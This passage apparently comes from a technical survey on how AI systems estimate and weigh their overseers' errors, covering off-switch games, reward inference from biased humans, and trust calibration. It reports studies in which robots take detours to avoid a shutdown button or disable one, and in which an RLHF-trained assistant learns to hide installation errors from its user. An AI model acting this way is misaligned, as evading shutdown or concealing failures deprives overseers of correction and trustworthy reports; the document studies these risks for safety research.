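The alternative, which Carey tested, is to hard-code the robot to shut down when told to, so that it doesn't use its own estimates to decide whether to obey. In the version where the faulty robot ignored the command, no strategy could give the human a positive expected result. With hard-coding, she can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it tries to take the risky one. She gets 1 unit in the 90 per cent of cases where the robot works properly and nothing in the rest, so she averages 0.9.

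The rule fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which it applies. When Carey gave the faulty robot a route around the point where the human could press the button, it took that route. With a large reward for shutting down, even a working robot shut down instead of doing anything useful. A shutdown reward equal to what the robot would have received by continuing worked if the detour carried a small penalty, but not if it brought a small benefit.

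Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) removes a different estimate, the robot's beliefs about which goals people actually have. Like the robot that asks twice for confirmation, this one aims to increase what people are able to achieve, and it still relies on a model of how they behave, including how often they err. It usually lets people pause it, but not if it expects them to do so too often or if they depend heavily on its help. In most cases it also disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently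 reduce what people can do. So even when a robot has no beliefs about people's goals, whether it lets them shut it down can still depend on its other estimates.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude language models, published in January 2026, gives a fixed priority to not undermining human oversight, because the model may be mistaken or have flawed values. This reason doesn't require the overseer to be especially reliable, since the model may also misjudge when the overseer is wrong.

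In the hotel example, such a rule is worthwhile roughly when the assistant is more likely to have the sign of its belief backwards than Alice is to give a wrong answer. Suppose Alice errs 10 per cent of the time and the confident assistant must always ask and accept her answer. If its belief is sound, the rule lowers the average result by 3.6 per decision. If the sign is backwards, so that the booking is really worth between −90 and 10, booking without asking yields −40 on average and asking yields −3.6, so the rule improves the result by 36.4. The rule is therefore better on average if the chance of a reversed belief is above 9 per cent. If Alice errs 30 per cent of the time, that threshold rises to about 30 per cent.

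The designer still has to estimate Alice's error rate to make this comparison, but a rough estimate is enough, whereas the confident assistant needed one precise enough to distinguish 1 per cent from 2 per cent. The designer can also consider faults the assistant can't detect in itself. Carey's faulty robot couldn't make the comparison because it didn't account for the possibility that its reward function was wrong.

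The drawback is that the assistant's valid objections count for less when the overseer is mistaken. If the assistant's belief is sound and Alice errs 10 per cent of the time, she will reject about nine good bookings in every hundred proposals, and each of those bookings is worth 45 on average. The assistant can tell her why it thinks she is wrong, but under the rule this helps only if she changes her mind. Making an exception when the assistant is confident wouldn't solve this, because an assistant with a reversed belief would be just as confident.

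The harm from a mistaken stop also depends on whether stopping is safe. The off-switch game gives shutdown a value of 0, so a mistaken stop loses only the good the action would have done. A car that obeys a toddler's stop command on a motorway can cause much more harm than that, so the rule has to specify whose commands count and how the machine can stop safely.

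## When the overseer's errors are systematic

A robot can have the correct error rate for its owner and still draw the wrong conclusion if her errors follow a pattern. Suppose she identifies 90 per cent of the items in the kitchen correctly and always gets the other 10 per cent wrong, because she mistakes the crystal for tumblers in the evening light. The robot's estimate of her accuracy, Ĉ = 0.9, is then correct.

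If the robot asks about a crystal glass three times, the overseer gives the same wrong label each time. A robot that treats her errors as independent multiplies its odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, with each label, so after three labels its odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. Two more labels bring them to 59,049 to 1. Trusting her less only delays this. With Ĉ = 0.6, the robot needs 17 labels instead of three to reach 729 to 1.

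If the overseer's errors were independent, the majority of her three labels would be right for 97.2 per cent of items. Here it is right for 90 per cent, while the robot is 99.9 per cent sure of every answer. A robot that knew she repeats her errors would count only her first label, so its odds that the label is right would stay at 9 to 1. With independent errors she would contradict herself on 27 per cent of the items, but she never does, so a robot that judged her by her consistency would think she was faultless.

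### Biases in planning

People also make systematic mistakes when they plan. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated such people because experimenters can't choose a real person's biases or check a learner's answer against that person's true reward function. They created the simulated planners by changing one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the possible outcomes.

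| Part of the equation | Simulated human |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Boltzmann-rational |
| Chances of each outcome | Misjudges her control over events, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| Size of each reward | Responds less and less to larger gains and losses, and may weigh losses more heavily |
| Adding up rewards | Cares about the most intense moment, not the total |
| Discounting the future | Short-sighted, or discounts the near future more steeply than the far future |

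The learner started with an exact description of each bias. In 20 small, randomly generated worlds, it could learn more from biased behaviour than from faultless behaviour if the bias had the right strength and the demonstrations were long enough. This was true of every bias except the one about the size of rewards.

A biased person may act differently under goals that would lead a faultless person to act the same way. In one of the tests, a simulated human crosses a five-by-five grid of slippery ice that has a hole and two rewards, the larger worth 4. A faultless human detours around the hole to reach the larger reward, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A human who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing, so an observer can infer its value from her route.

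The effect also appeared in a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so her demonstrations taught the learner almost nothing, and it still gave the true reward a probability of about 25 per cent. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. With her demonstrations, the probability was about 50 per cent on a geometric average.

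The short-sighted human misleads a learner that models her as Boltzmann-rational. If she plans at most four steps ahead and only the smaller reward is within range, she walks to it without considering the larger one. The learner treats her route as a choice between the two, so it infers that the smaller reward is worth nearly as much. Chan and colleagues' learner used β̂ = 10. If her route came down to a single choice between rewards of 1 and 4, the learner would put the probability of her picking the smaller at about 1 in 10 trillion. It would therefore favor almost any other reward function over the true one, and further demonstrations would make it more certain of its mistake.

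Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model did far more harm than any differences between the biases. The learner could even do worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. In the random worlds, which had 64 candidate reward functions, doing worse would mean giving the true one a probability below the 1 in 64 of a blind guess. Some of this harm may come from the high β̂, which makes any unexplained choice count heavily.

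An approximate description of the bias was often enough to avoid most of the damage. A learner given the type of bias but not its strength usually outperformed the Boltzmann learner. So did one that modeled a human as discounting the future too steeply when she actually planned only a few steps ahead.

### Fitting β to a biased person

A designer who can't describe the bias could keep the Boltzmann model and lower β̂ until it fits, so that the learner treats the bias as noise. Ghosal and colleagues had found that a fitted β̂ works well for Boltzmann-rational people, and they also tested it on simulated people with three of these biases. When the learner learned from demonstrations, the fitted β̂ gave lower regret than the default of 1 for short-sighted people and for those who cared mainly about the most intense moment, but no improvement for people who were too optimistic or too pessimistic.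 Even where fitting helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the bias.

The method requires a β̂ measured on one goal to also fit another. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting value was almost the same whatever the goal, but for optimists it varied. When people were extremely optimistic or pessimistic, no combination of reward function and β̂ produced behaviour close to theirs.

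However, a model can fit a person's behaviour well and still infer the wrong goal. When the simulated person was extremely short-sighted, the fitted β̂ was stable and the model matched her behaviour closely. The learner still did worse than one that knew about the bias, because many different reward functions fitted her behaviour equally well.

### Is a nearly correct model good enough?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so designers need to know how much a small inaccuracy matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one. It measures the gap between the person and the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero if the model gives every choice the correct probability and grows when the person often makes choices to which the model gives low probability.

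When actions vary continuously, a small error in the learner's model of a person can lead it to a badly wrong estimate of that person's goal. For any set of demonstrations and any D above zero, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than D, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The demonstrations show this person's most likely actions, so the error isn't due to unlucky data.

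Their example works like a dimmer switch that the owner can set anywhere from 0 to 1. The robot has to infer whether she likes dark rooms or bright ones. She follows the Boltzmann model with one exception: if she likes the dark, she greatly overvalues a tiny range of settings around full brightness. The range is so narrow that she seldom chooses a setting in it, so the model describes her almost perfectly. But if the robot sees a single setting in that range, it concludes that she likes bright rooms.

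The example depends on placing the quirk exactly where the robot's only observation falls. Over many evenings, the robot would mostly see her choose dark settings. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice and prove a more hopeful result under two extra assumptions:

- The demonstrations single out one best-fitting set of reward parameters, θ.
- The choice probabilities of both the person and the model are strongly log-concave in θ. For every action, the logarithm of its probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c as θ changes, where c is above zero.

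The learner's average squared error is then limited by

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is now an average over the situations the person actually encounters. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error, although D has to fall to a quarter to halve the limit on the distance between θ̂ and θ.

The limit can still be loose. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses between two options whose values differ by θ, where θ ranges from −5 to 5. Then c is about 0.0066, so even a D of 0.01 allows an error of about 1.7 units. Log-concavity can also fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where moving up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The probability of moving up then has two peaks as θ varies, so it is not log-concave.

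Their experiments support the optimistic answer. In gridworlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated chance, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with D. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways.

The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true overseer. As they moved the learner's model of the overseer from a near-perfect pilot towards this policy, the learner's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved. But in all these tests the learner had to infer only one number, so few rival goals could explain the same behaviour.

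### Which departures are harmless

Skalse and Abate showed that a learner assuming the Boltzmann model can often find the best behaviour even when the overseer's errors don't follow that model. But the learner may also need to rank every possible course of action, in case the best one is unavailable. Their first paper gives the exact conditions under which it can do each, assuming unlimited data and a learner that has to choose among all possible reward functions.

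| What the overseer is really like | Finds the best behaviour | Ranks all behaviour correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational with a different β, even one that depends on her goal | Yes | Yes |
| Not Boltzmann-rational, but might take any action, and the best actions are always the likeliest | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| In some situation, the best actions are not the likeliest | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
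| Discounts the future differently from what the learner assumes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Has different beliefs about what her actions lead to | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The owner who mistakes crystal for tumblers belongs in the third row. She is right about 90 per cent of items, but that doesn't change her row, because the condition has to hold in every situation. An owner who is right only 60 per cent of the time about each item meets the condition if there are two places to choose from. The short-sighted human belongs in the fourth row, and the optimist in the fifth.

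In that paper, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would still lead to a nearly correct ranking. In a later paper, they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all behaviour identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the learner with a reward function about 0.5 or more from the true one. The same is true of errors about the effects of actions.

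The problem arises because some rewards don't affect behaviour. Suppose a reward function gives the owner 99 units for entering the kitchen and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. If she discounts by a factor of 0.99 per step, the reward and the penalty cancel exactly, so they don't change what she does, and a learner that assumes 0.99 can't rule this reward function out. If her true factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only 98 when she enters, and each short visit earns her 1 unit. If the reward and penalty were a thousand times larger, each visit would earn 1,000 units, which could outweigh everything she actually cares about.

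Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the candidate reward functions may remove such cases, as long as the true one remains a candidate. This helps explain why the experiments look more encouraging. Their learners chose from short lists or inferred a single number, so they had little opportunity to add large rewards and penalties that cancel out. The theorem shows what can go wrong without such limits, but not how often that would happen.

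The later paper also proves that tiny changes in the observed behaviour can mislead learners. An owner with β = 1 who prefers the cupboard by 0.01 units chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time. One who prefers the shelf by 0.01 units chooses the cupboard 49.75 per cent of the time, so a slight disturbance could make either owner look like the other. The distance measure ignores the size of rewards and treats this mix-up as the worst possible error, even though the owner would lose only 0.01 units per glass.

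Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, because two rewards can have similar parameters and still rank behaviour in opposite orders. They also point out that several rewards usually fit the demonstrations equally well. The hopeful bound therefore covers fewer cases than the experiments might suggest.

### When the overseer can't see everything

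An overseer who reasons perfectly will still make systematic mistakes if she sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a system learns a reward function from people's comparisons and then trains on it. In the paper's example, an AI assistant installs software while the user reads a log, and the assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. When the log doesn't mention a program, the user can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

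Suppose the overseer values skipping the program at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −8. If she thinks an empty log conceals a failure with probability p, she values the empty log at −8p, so she prefers it to a visible error whenever p is below 62.5 per cent. Standard RLHF assumes she saw everything, so the reward it learns favours hiding errors.

This user has no fixed error rate, because her accuracy depends on what the assistant does. Her judgements are sound while the assistant leaves errors visible, but once it learns to hide them, she is wrong about every failed installation. Training would then have made any earlier estimate of her accuracy far too high.

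Too much suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message unless the assistant asks for a detailed log, which the user would rather not read. The assistant learns to produce the log anyway if she doubts that silence means success, and learns to skip the installation if she trusts silence too readily.

Lang and colleagues call the two faults deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the system appears to perform better by making the overseer overestimate it more. In overjustification, it reduces her underestimation but leaves her worse off. They prove that at least one of these faults occurs when three conditions hold: what she sees is fully determined by what happened, standard RLHF produces behaviour that isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour wouldn't look best to her.

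The researchers then gave the learner an exact description of what a simulated user saw and believed. Standard RLHF failed in all four test settings, while the learner with this description found the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, it still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so her feedback can't reveal how much the difference would matter to her. The theory predicted the same ambiguity in one of the three successful settings, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

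If there is no such ambiguity, a small enough error in the description of her beliefs causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred values. But the description would have to cover her beliefs about every possible course of events, and nobody could write that down for a complex task.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, the broad properties a person cares about. It cites an early experiment in which people watching a simulated robot hand on video sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong movement. A learner that knew what they believed could conclude that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball. Likewise, the household robot could treat an objection made in poor light as evidence about tumblers and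 leave the crystal where it is.

Knowing what an overseer believes may not be enough to work out what she values. Suppose a robot's owner cares about breakage and mess, and rates a broken glass with shards on the floor at −12. If the robot sweeps up the shards, she believes nothing happened and rates the scene 0. A robot that models her beliefs won't take the 0 as approval of hidden breakages, but it still doesn't know how much of the −12 was for the mess. If she rates spilled flour at −2, and that mess is as bad as the shards, the robot can work out that she would rate a hidden breakage at −10 if she knew about it, even though she has never recognised one.

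Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the overseer's feedback determines the value of every possible outcome. This holds whenever the true features of each outcome are a weighted sum of the features she believes are present in the scenes she rates. Adding the flour completed the robot's model, which was incomplete with only the broken glass and the empty floor.

The robot's model can stand in for its owner's even if their features differ, provided a linear translation turns its features into hers, both for what really happens and for what she believes she sees. The robot's model must also be complete. A longer list of features makes the translation easier to find, but it can also require more varied feedback to settle the value of each one. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large pretrained AI models. Their paper is theoretical, so it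 is still unclear whether those representations contain a usable translation of a person's beliefs.

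## Whether the learner can find out the true error rate

A robot that starts with the wrong error rate could try to correct it by counting its owner's mistakes. But it can recognise a mistake only if it knows what she was trying to do, and her behaviour is its main evidence about that. If she keeps putting the crystal with the tumblers, she may be misjudging the glasses, or she may want the crystal there.

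### Why behaviour isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things. Her reward function captures what she wants, and her planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all her skills and biases. They suppose that a learner already knows what she would do in every situation, which means that further observation can't help. Even then, the learner can't rule out any reward function, because some planner would turn each one into the behaviour it sees. These are some of the explanations that always fit:

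| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She would behave this way whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what she does | She always picks the worst action |
| The opposite of her true goal | Her true planner, but treating every gain as a loss |

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, a common way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. An explanation in which she wants nothing needs only that description and a little extra code, so it is about as short as possible. Reversing both the goal and the planner in the true explanation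 adds almost nothing to its length.

The true explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify her biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their results also assume a programming language in which the basic operations are short to write.

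Seeing how the overseer reaches her decisions might help. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both of these opposite goals. Seeing her thoughts would show which goal she had, but only to someone who knew what each thought referred to.

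Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

The standard error models already contain strong assumptions of this kind, which rule out most of the absurd explanations but not a reversed goal. An owner with an accuracy of 0.8 gives the same pattern of labels as one with an accuracy of 0.2 who wants every glass in the opposite place. A robot that assumes its owner is right more often than not is making a normative assumption, though usually a sensible one.

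Under the Boltzmann model, the robot also can't separate β from the size of the reward, because the owner's choices depend only on their product. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate that product from how often a teacher picks the worse of two options. An owner who picks the worse shelf one time in ten could have a β of 2.2 if the better shelf is worth 1 unit more, or 0.44 if it is worth 5 units more.

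### How distrust feeds on itself

A robot can judge its owner's accuracy against its own beliefs, but this goes wrong if those beliefs are wrong. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that a glass belongs on the top shelf, when it belongs in the cupboard. It thinks its owner is equally likely to be 90 per cent accurate or just guessing. She says the top shelf is wrong. The robot expects a reliable owner to say this with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, and a guessing owner with probability 0.5. Her correct objection therefore lowers the robot's estimate of the chance that she is reliable from 50 per cent to 22 per cent.

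The table continues the example with valid objections to other placements, each of which the robot was also 95 per cent sure about.

| Valid objections | Chance that she is reliable | Confidence in the latest placement after she objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 2 | 7% | 93% |
| 3 | 2% | 94% |

If the robot had known that she was 90 per cent accurate, each objection would have lowered its confidence in that placement to 68 per cent. Instead, each objection has less effect than the last. The second raises the robot's confidence in the first placement from 89 per cent to 93, because the robot now has less reason to believe her about either placement.

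This reasoning would be correct if the robot were right on 95 per cent of such placements, and it still works if the robot is somewhat overconfident. An approval multiplies the odds that she is reliable by 1.72, while an objection divides them by about 3.6. If she is 90 per cent accurate, the robot will eventually recognise this as long as it is right on at least three quarters of these placements. Below that, further labels will convince it that she is guessing.

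An AI that distrusts its overseer can also stop getting the evidence that would correct its estimate. In the off-switch game, the robot stops asking the human once its estimate of her error rate passes a threshold, so it no longer sees her answers. Freedman and colleagues warn of a similar problem when a system learns from several teachers. If its estimates of the teachers' rationality are biased against some groups, it may consult those groups too rarely and miss important perspectives.

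### What economists have found

Economists have studied a similar process in people deciding which news sources to trust. In a model by Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, a person compares each source's reports with her own reasoning, which she believes is unbiased. The model measures accuracy by correlation with the truth. After many reports,

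trust in a source = its correlation with her reasoning / the accuracy she assumes for her reasoning.

Suppose a learner's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a source has an accuracy of 0.6. The correlation between them is 0.12, and dividing by 0.2 gives the source's correct accuracy of 0.6. But if the learner believes her own accuracy is 0.6, she divides by 0.6 and estimates the source's accuracy as 0.2. She can't detect this mistake from the reports alone, because she can infer only the product of the two accuracies from them. A robot that overestimates its own accuracy will underestimate that of its overseers for the same reason.

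A small bias can also make a poor source look better than a good one. Suppose a person's reasoning has a correlation of 0.1 with her political side's position. She then places a trust of 0.65 in a source with an accuracy of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.7 with that position, but only 0.6 in a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6. Gentzkow and colleagues find that seeing a wider range of sources doesn't necessarily help. They also show that, as in the problem of the reversed goal, a person with no source she trusts in advance can never tell whether a given source is accurate, useless or reliably wrong.

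Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, study a mistake they call pre-screening. People use what an expert says to judge the expert's credibility, then use that revised judgement to interpret the same statement. The robot would do this if it lowered the chance that its owner was reliable to 22 per cent and then used that figure to weigh the objection that had lowered it. It would remain 93 per cent sure of the first placement instead of 89. A designer could introduce this error accidentally by estimating trust from a set of labels and then applying that estimate to the same labels. Hsiaw and Cheng predict that first impressions of credibility have lasting effects and that under-trust is hard to undo.

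More data doesn't always solve the problem either. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that slight uncertainty about what signals mean can leave two people in lasting disagreement, even if both see the same endless stream of signals. The paper gives the example of a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. A few papers in it would count in a candidate's favour, but 2,000 would make her doubt what she had heard.

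The same can happen with a single glass. Suppose the owner objects to its placement in 70 per cent of thousands of independent labels. Either the placement is wrong and her accuracy is 0.7, or it is right and her accuracy is 0.3. If the robot started out 95 per cent sure that the placement was right, and considered an accuracy of 0.7 ten times as likely as 0.3, it remains about 66 per cent sure however many labels it gets. If it had known that her accuracy was 0.7, it could have concluded from the labels that the placement was wrong.

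In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Horner and Onuchic (2026) find that judges with more precise information of their own are more likely to identify the real expert. A robot that knows little has the most to gain from a reliable overseer but is therefore the least able to recognise one, so it needs some other check on her answers.

### Tasks with a known goal

One check is to give the overseer a goal that the robot already knows. The owner might agree to sort the glasses by height for an afternoon, so that any departure from that order counts as a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues' fitted β̂ came from a calibration phase of this kind, with four randomly chosen reward functions and five pieces of feedback on each. The robot then chose the β̂ that made the person's feedback most probable, by maximising the sum over all her choices c of

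β̂·r(c) − log Σ exp(β̂·r(c′)).

Because r is known, the robot only has to fit β̂. If the overseer made 20 comparisons between options that differed by 1 unit and got 16 right, the best fit would be log(16/4), or about 1.4. If she got all 20 right, a higher β̂ would always fit better, so the robot would need a cap or a prior to avoid treating her as infallible.

The method assumes that she pursues an assigned goal as well as she pursues her own. She might take less care over an exercise, or more care because she knows it is a test. The calibration conditions also have to match those in which the robot is used. If she calibrates the robot in daylight, it will underestimate her error rate in the evening, when she mistakes crystal for tumblers.

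Ghosal and colleagues say they chose this method for simplicity, not practicality. They suggest that a designer could instead fit β̂ to feedback about an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards. That avoids the exercise, but the robot then needs something else to set the scale of the reward, such as the fixed length of the reward vector in their experiments.

### Agreement among several overseers

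A learner with several overseers can estimate their error rates by comparing their answers. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to do this for a group of observers when nobody knows the right answers. The method starts with a rough guess at each answer, such as the majority view, and estimates how often each observer disagrees with it. It then improves the guesses by giving more weight to the more accurate observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

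With three overseers whose errors are independent, the principle is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the owner, her partner and her son label the same glasses. The owner and her partner agree 74 per cent of the time, the owner and her son 58 per cent, and the partner and son 56 per cent. For overseers with accuracies C₁ and C₂,

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2C₁ − 1)(2C₂ − 1).

Three pairs give three equations, and one solution is an accuracy of 0.9 for the owner, 0.8 for her partner and 0.6 for her son. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 fit equally well, so the robot still has to assume that the family is right more often than not.

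Independence matters more. Suppose both adults mistake the crystal glasses, which are 10 per cent of the total, for tumblers but make no other mistakes, and their son makes none. The adults always agree with each other and agree with him 90 per cent of the time. The equations then give each adult an accuracy of 1 and the son 0.9, when each adult's true accuracy is 0.9 and the son's is 1.

Some methods apply the same idea to people who rate AI outputs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a table for each rater of how often they give each answer for each true preference. Unlike a single error rate, the table can represent a rater who leans towards one answer. But the method assumes that a true preference exists, so it can treat a real difference in taste as an error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes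 giving each rater a separate β as a common approach.

*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for understanding emotions, estimates its raters' reliability together with the scores of the items they compare. It starts from a prior with an average reliability of 0.83, and this prior most affects the estimates for raters who have made few comparisons. The paper describes the result as a model estimate of reliability, not an independent measure of accuracy.

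Other methods test whether people or AI judges give consistent answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring raters on whether their answers stay the same over time and when the wording or order of the options changes. *RAR²* (2026) has a judge apply each grading rule to the same responses several times, then selects rules whose scores reflect stable differences between responses rather than changes in the judge's verdict. Such tests can detect careless answers, but someone who makes the same mistake every time would pass them all, such as an owner who mistakes the crystal for tumblers every evening.

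Freedman and colleagues also assume that all teachers share the same values, though teachers can differ in β and in how much it costs to ask them. In their main example, a system helps a student choose conferences. At each step it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors which kinds of paper are most relevant to her. One professor answers at random, one almost at random (β = 0.01) and one very reliably (β = 50). In 25 simulated runs on each of 20 tasks, the system learned the student's interests more accurately when it chose which professor to ask than when it picked one at random.

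The system knew the professors' β values in that experiment. Freedman and colleagues propose estimating them by comparing teachers' answers to the same question, because the unknown difference in value is then the same for every teacher. This gives the ratios between the teachers' β values, but the system has to know which answer is right. In 100 simulations with true β values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, which Freedman and colleagues consider accurate. The typical error was therefore about 0.25, which is small enough to tell the two teachers apart but too large to show that the teacher with a β of 0.01 is almost guessing.

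### Checking labels against the robot's own rewards

Some learners also receive rewards from their environment, as Advise does when it plays Pac-Man. Yamagata and colleagues used these rewards to estimate the accuracy of each trainer, their term for an overseer. For each action in each situation, the learner:

1. combines its own experience, the trainer's labels and its current Ĉ to find the probability P that the action is best
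2. uses P to revise Ĉ, then repeats both steps.

If the action has h₊ "right" labels and h₋ "wrong" ones, the revised estimate is

Ĉ = (P·h₊ + (1 − P)·h₋) / (h₊ + h₋).

Ĉ is the share of labels that the learner expects to be correct. Suppose an action has seven "right" labels and three "wrong" ones. If the learner's probability that the action is right, P, is 0.9, Ĉ is 0.66. If P is 0.1, the same labels give 0.34. The learner's opinion of the action can therefore lead it to mistake a good trainer for a bad one. To limit this, the method averages its estimates over many situations and gives more weight to those where the learner has more labels and has learned larger values for its actions.

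Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on a small Pac-Man board with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracies ranged evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each gave feedback on about a fifth of the learner's moves. All eight estimates converged on the true values, and the learner did better than one with no trainers or one that fixed Ĉ at 0.8 for everyone. Fixing Ĉ at 0.8 gives every trainer the same weight, although their average accuracy is only 0.55. A learner that estimates each accuracy can reverse the feedback of the worst trainers and rely most on the best.

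The method assumes that the environment rewards what the overseer wants. That was true by design in this test, because the trainers' answer key came from a learner trained on the same game rewards. The household robot usually has no such reward, and if it has a faulty one, it will treat the overseer's valid objections as signs that the overseer is unreliable. Yamagata and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and advise the people running the system to check both the trainer and the reward function when a trainer's estimated reliability is low.

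The method also estimates a single accuracy for each trainer across all situations. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating accuracy separately for groups of situations, which could show that an owner is unreliable only with crystal.

### Learning the biases

A learner could try to learn the overseer's whole planner instead of estimating one number. Shah and colleagues did this in 2019 with a neural network that learned how simulated people turned goals into actions. To avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, they assumed either that the learner knew the goal in some tasks or that the person's planning was close to optimal. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning. Horter and colleagues summarise such work as often finding that including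 known biases helps.

### Corrections that fit no goal the robot knows

A correction can look irrational because the robot's candidate goals leave out what the person cares about. Bobu and colleagues studied this with robot arms that people correct by pushing them. Suppose an arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop, and its candidate goals involve only the cup's height and angle. Its owner pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, and accidentally lowers it slightly. A robot with a high, fixed β̂ infers that she wants the cup lower.

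Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β̂ from the correction itself. If a much smaller push could have produced the same change in height and angle, the correction looks inefficient under every goal the robot can represent, so the robot lowers β̂ and learns little from the push.

This prevents the false lesson about height, but the robot also learns nothing about the laptop. It will carry the next cup over the laptop too, and the owner will have to push the robot away again even though she made no mistake. Discounting her correction is a reasonable precaution if the robot's usual behaviour is harmless, but here it leaves her laptop at risk.

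The robot can check whether noise is a good explanation for her sideways pushes. If they were random, they would go left about as often as right, and eight in a row in the same direction would happen only one time in 128. Such a run suggests that the robot is missing something or that she has a consistent bias, and the robot should ask her which. In later work, Bobu and colleagues had the robot respond to a low β̂ by asking the person to demonstrate the missing feature. This works if she is right about what matters. If she is protecting a laptop she has forgotten is broken, the robot will learn to protect it too.

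## Learning from demonstrators of unknown skill

A company that wants to teach robots to unload dishwashers will probably start with recordings of many people steering a robot arm. Some of these people will be skilled and others clumsy, and often nobody knows which are which. The learner has to decide how much to copy each person.

The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict what the demonstrators did in each situation, and the robot then acts on those predictions. It gives every demonstration equal weight, as if nobody made mistakes. Of the three kinds of alternative, one estimates how good each demonstrator or demonstration is, one needs only a ranking, and one assumes that bad demonstrations are a minority. All three drop the assumption that everyone is an expert, but each depends on something else being correct.

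### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, gave each demonstrator a skill level ρ between 0 and 1. When the robot has a fixed list of actions, a demonstrator follows the best policy π* with probability ρ and otherwise picks at random:

P(demonstrator picks a) = ρ × π*(a) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions).

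The data identify who gave each demonstration but not how skilled they are. The method searches for the policy and the skill levels, ρ, that together make the recorded actions most probable. People whose actions look random get a low ρ, so their demonstrations have less influence on the policy. If every ρ is 1, the method reduces to behavioural cloning.

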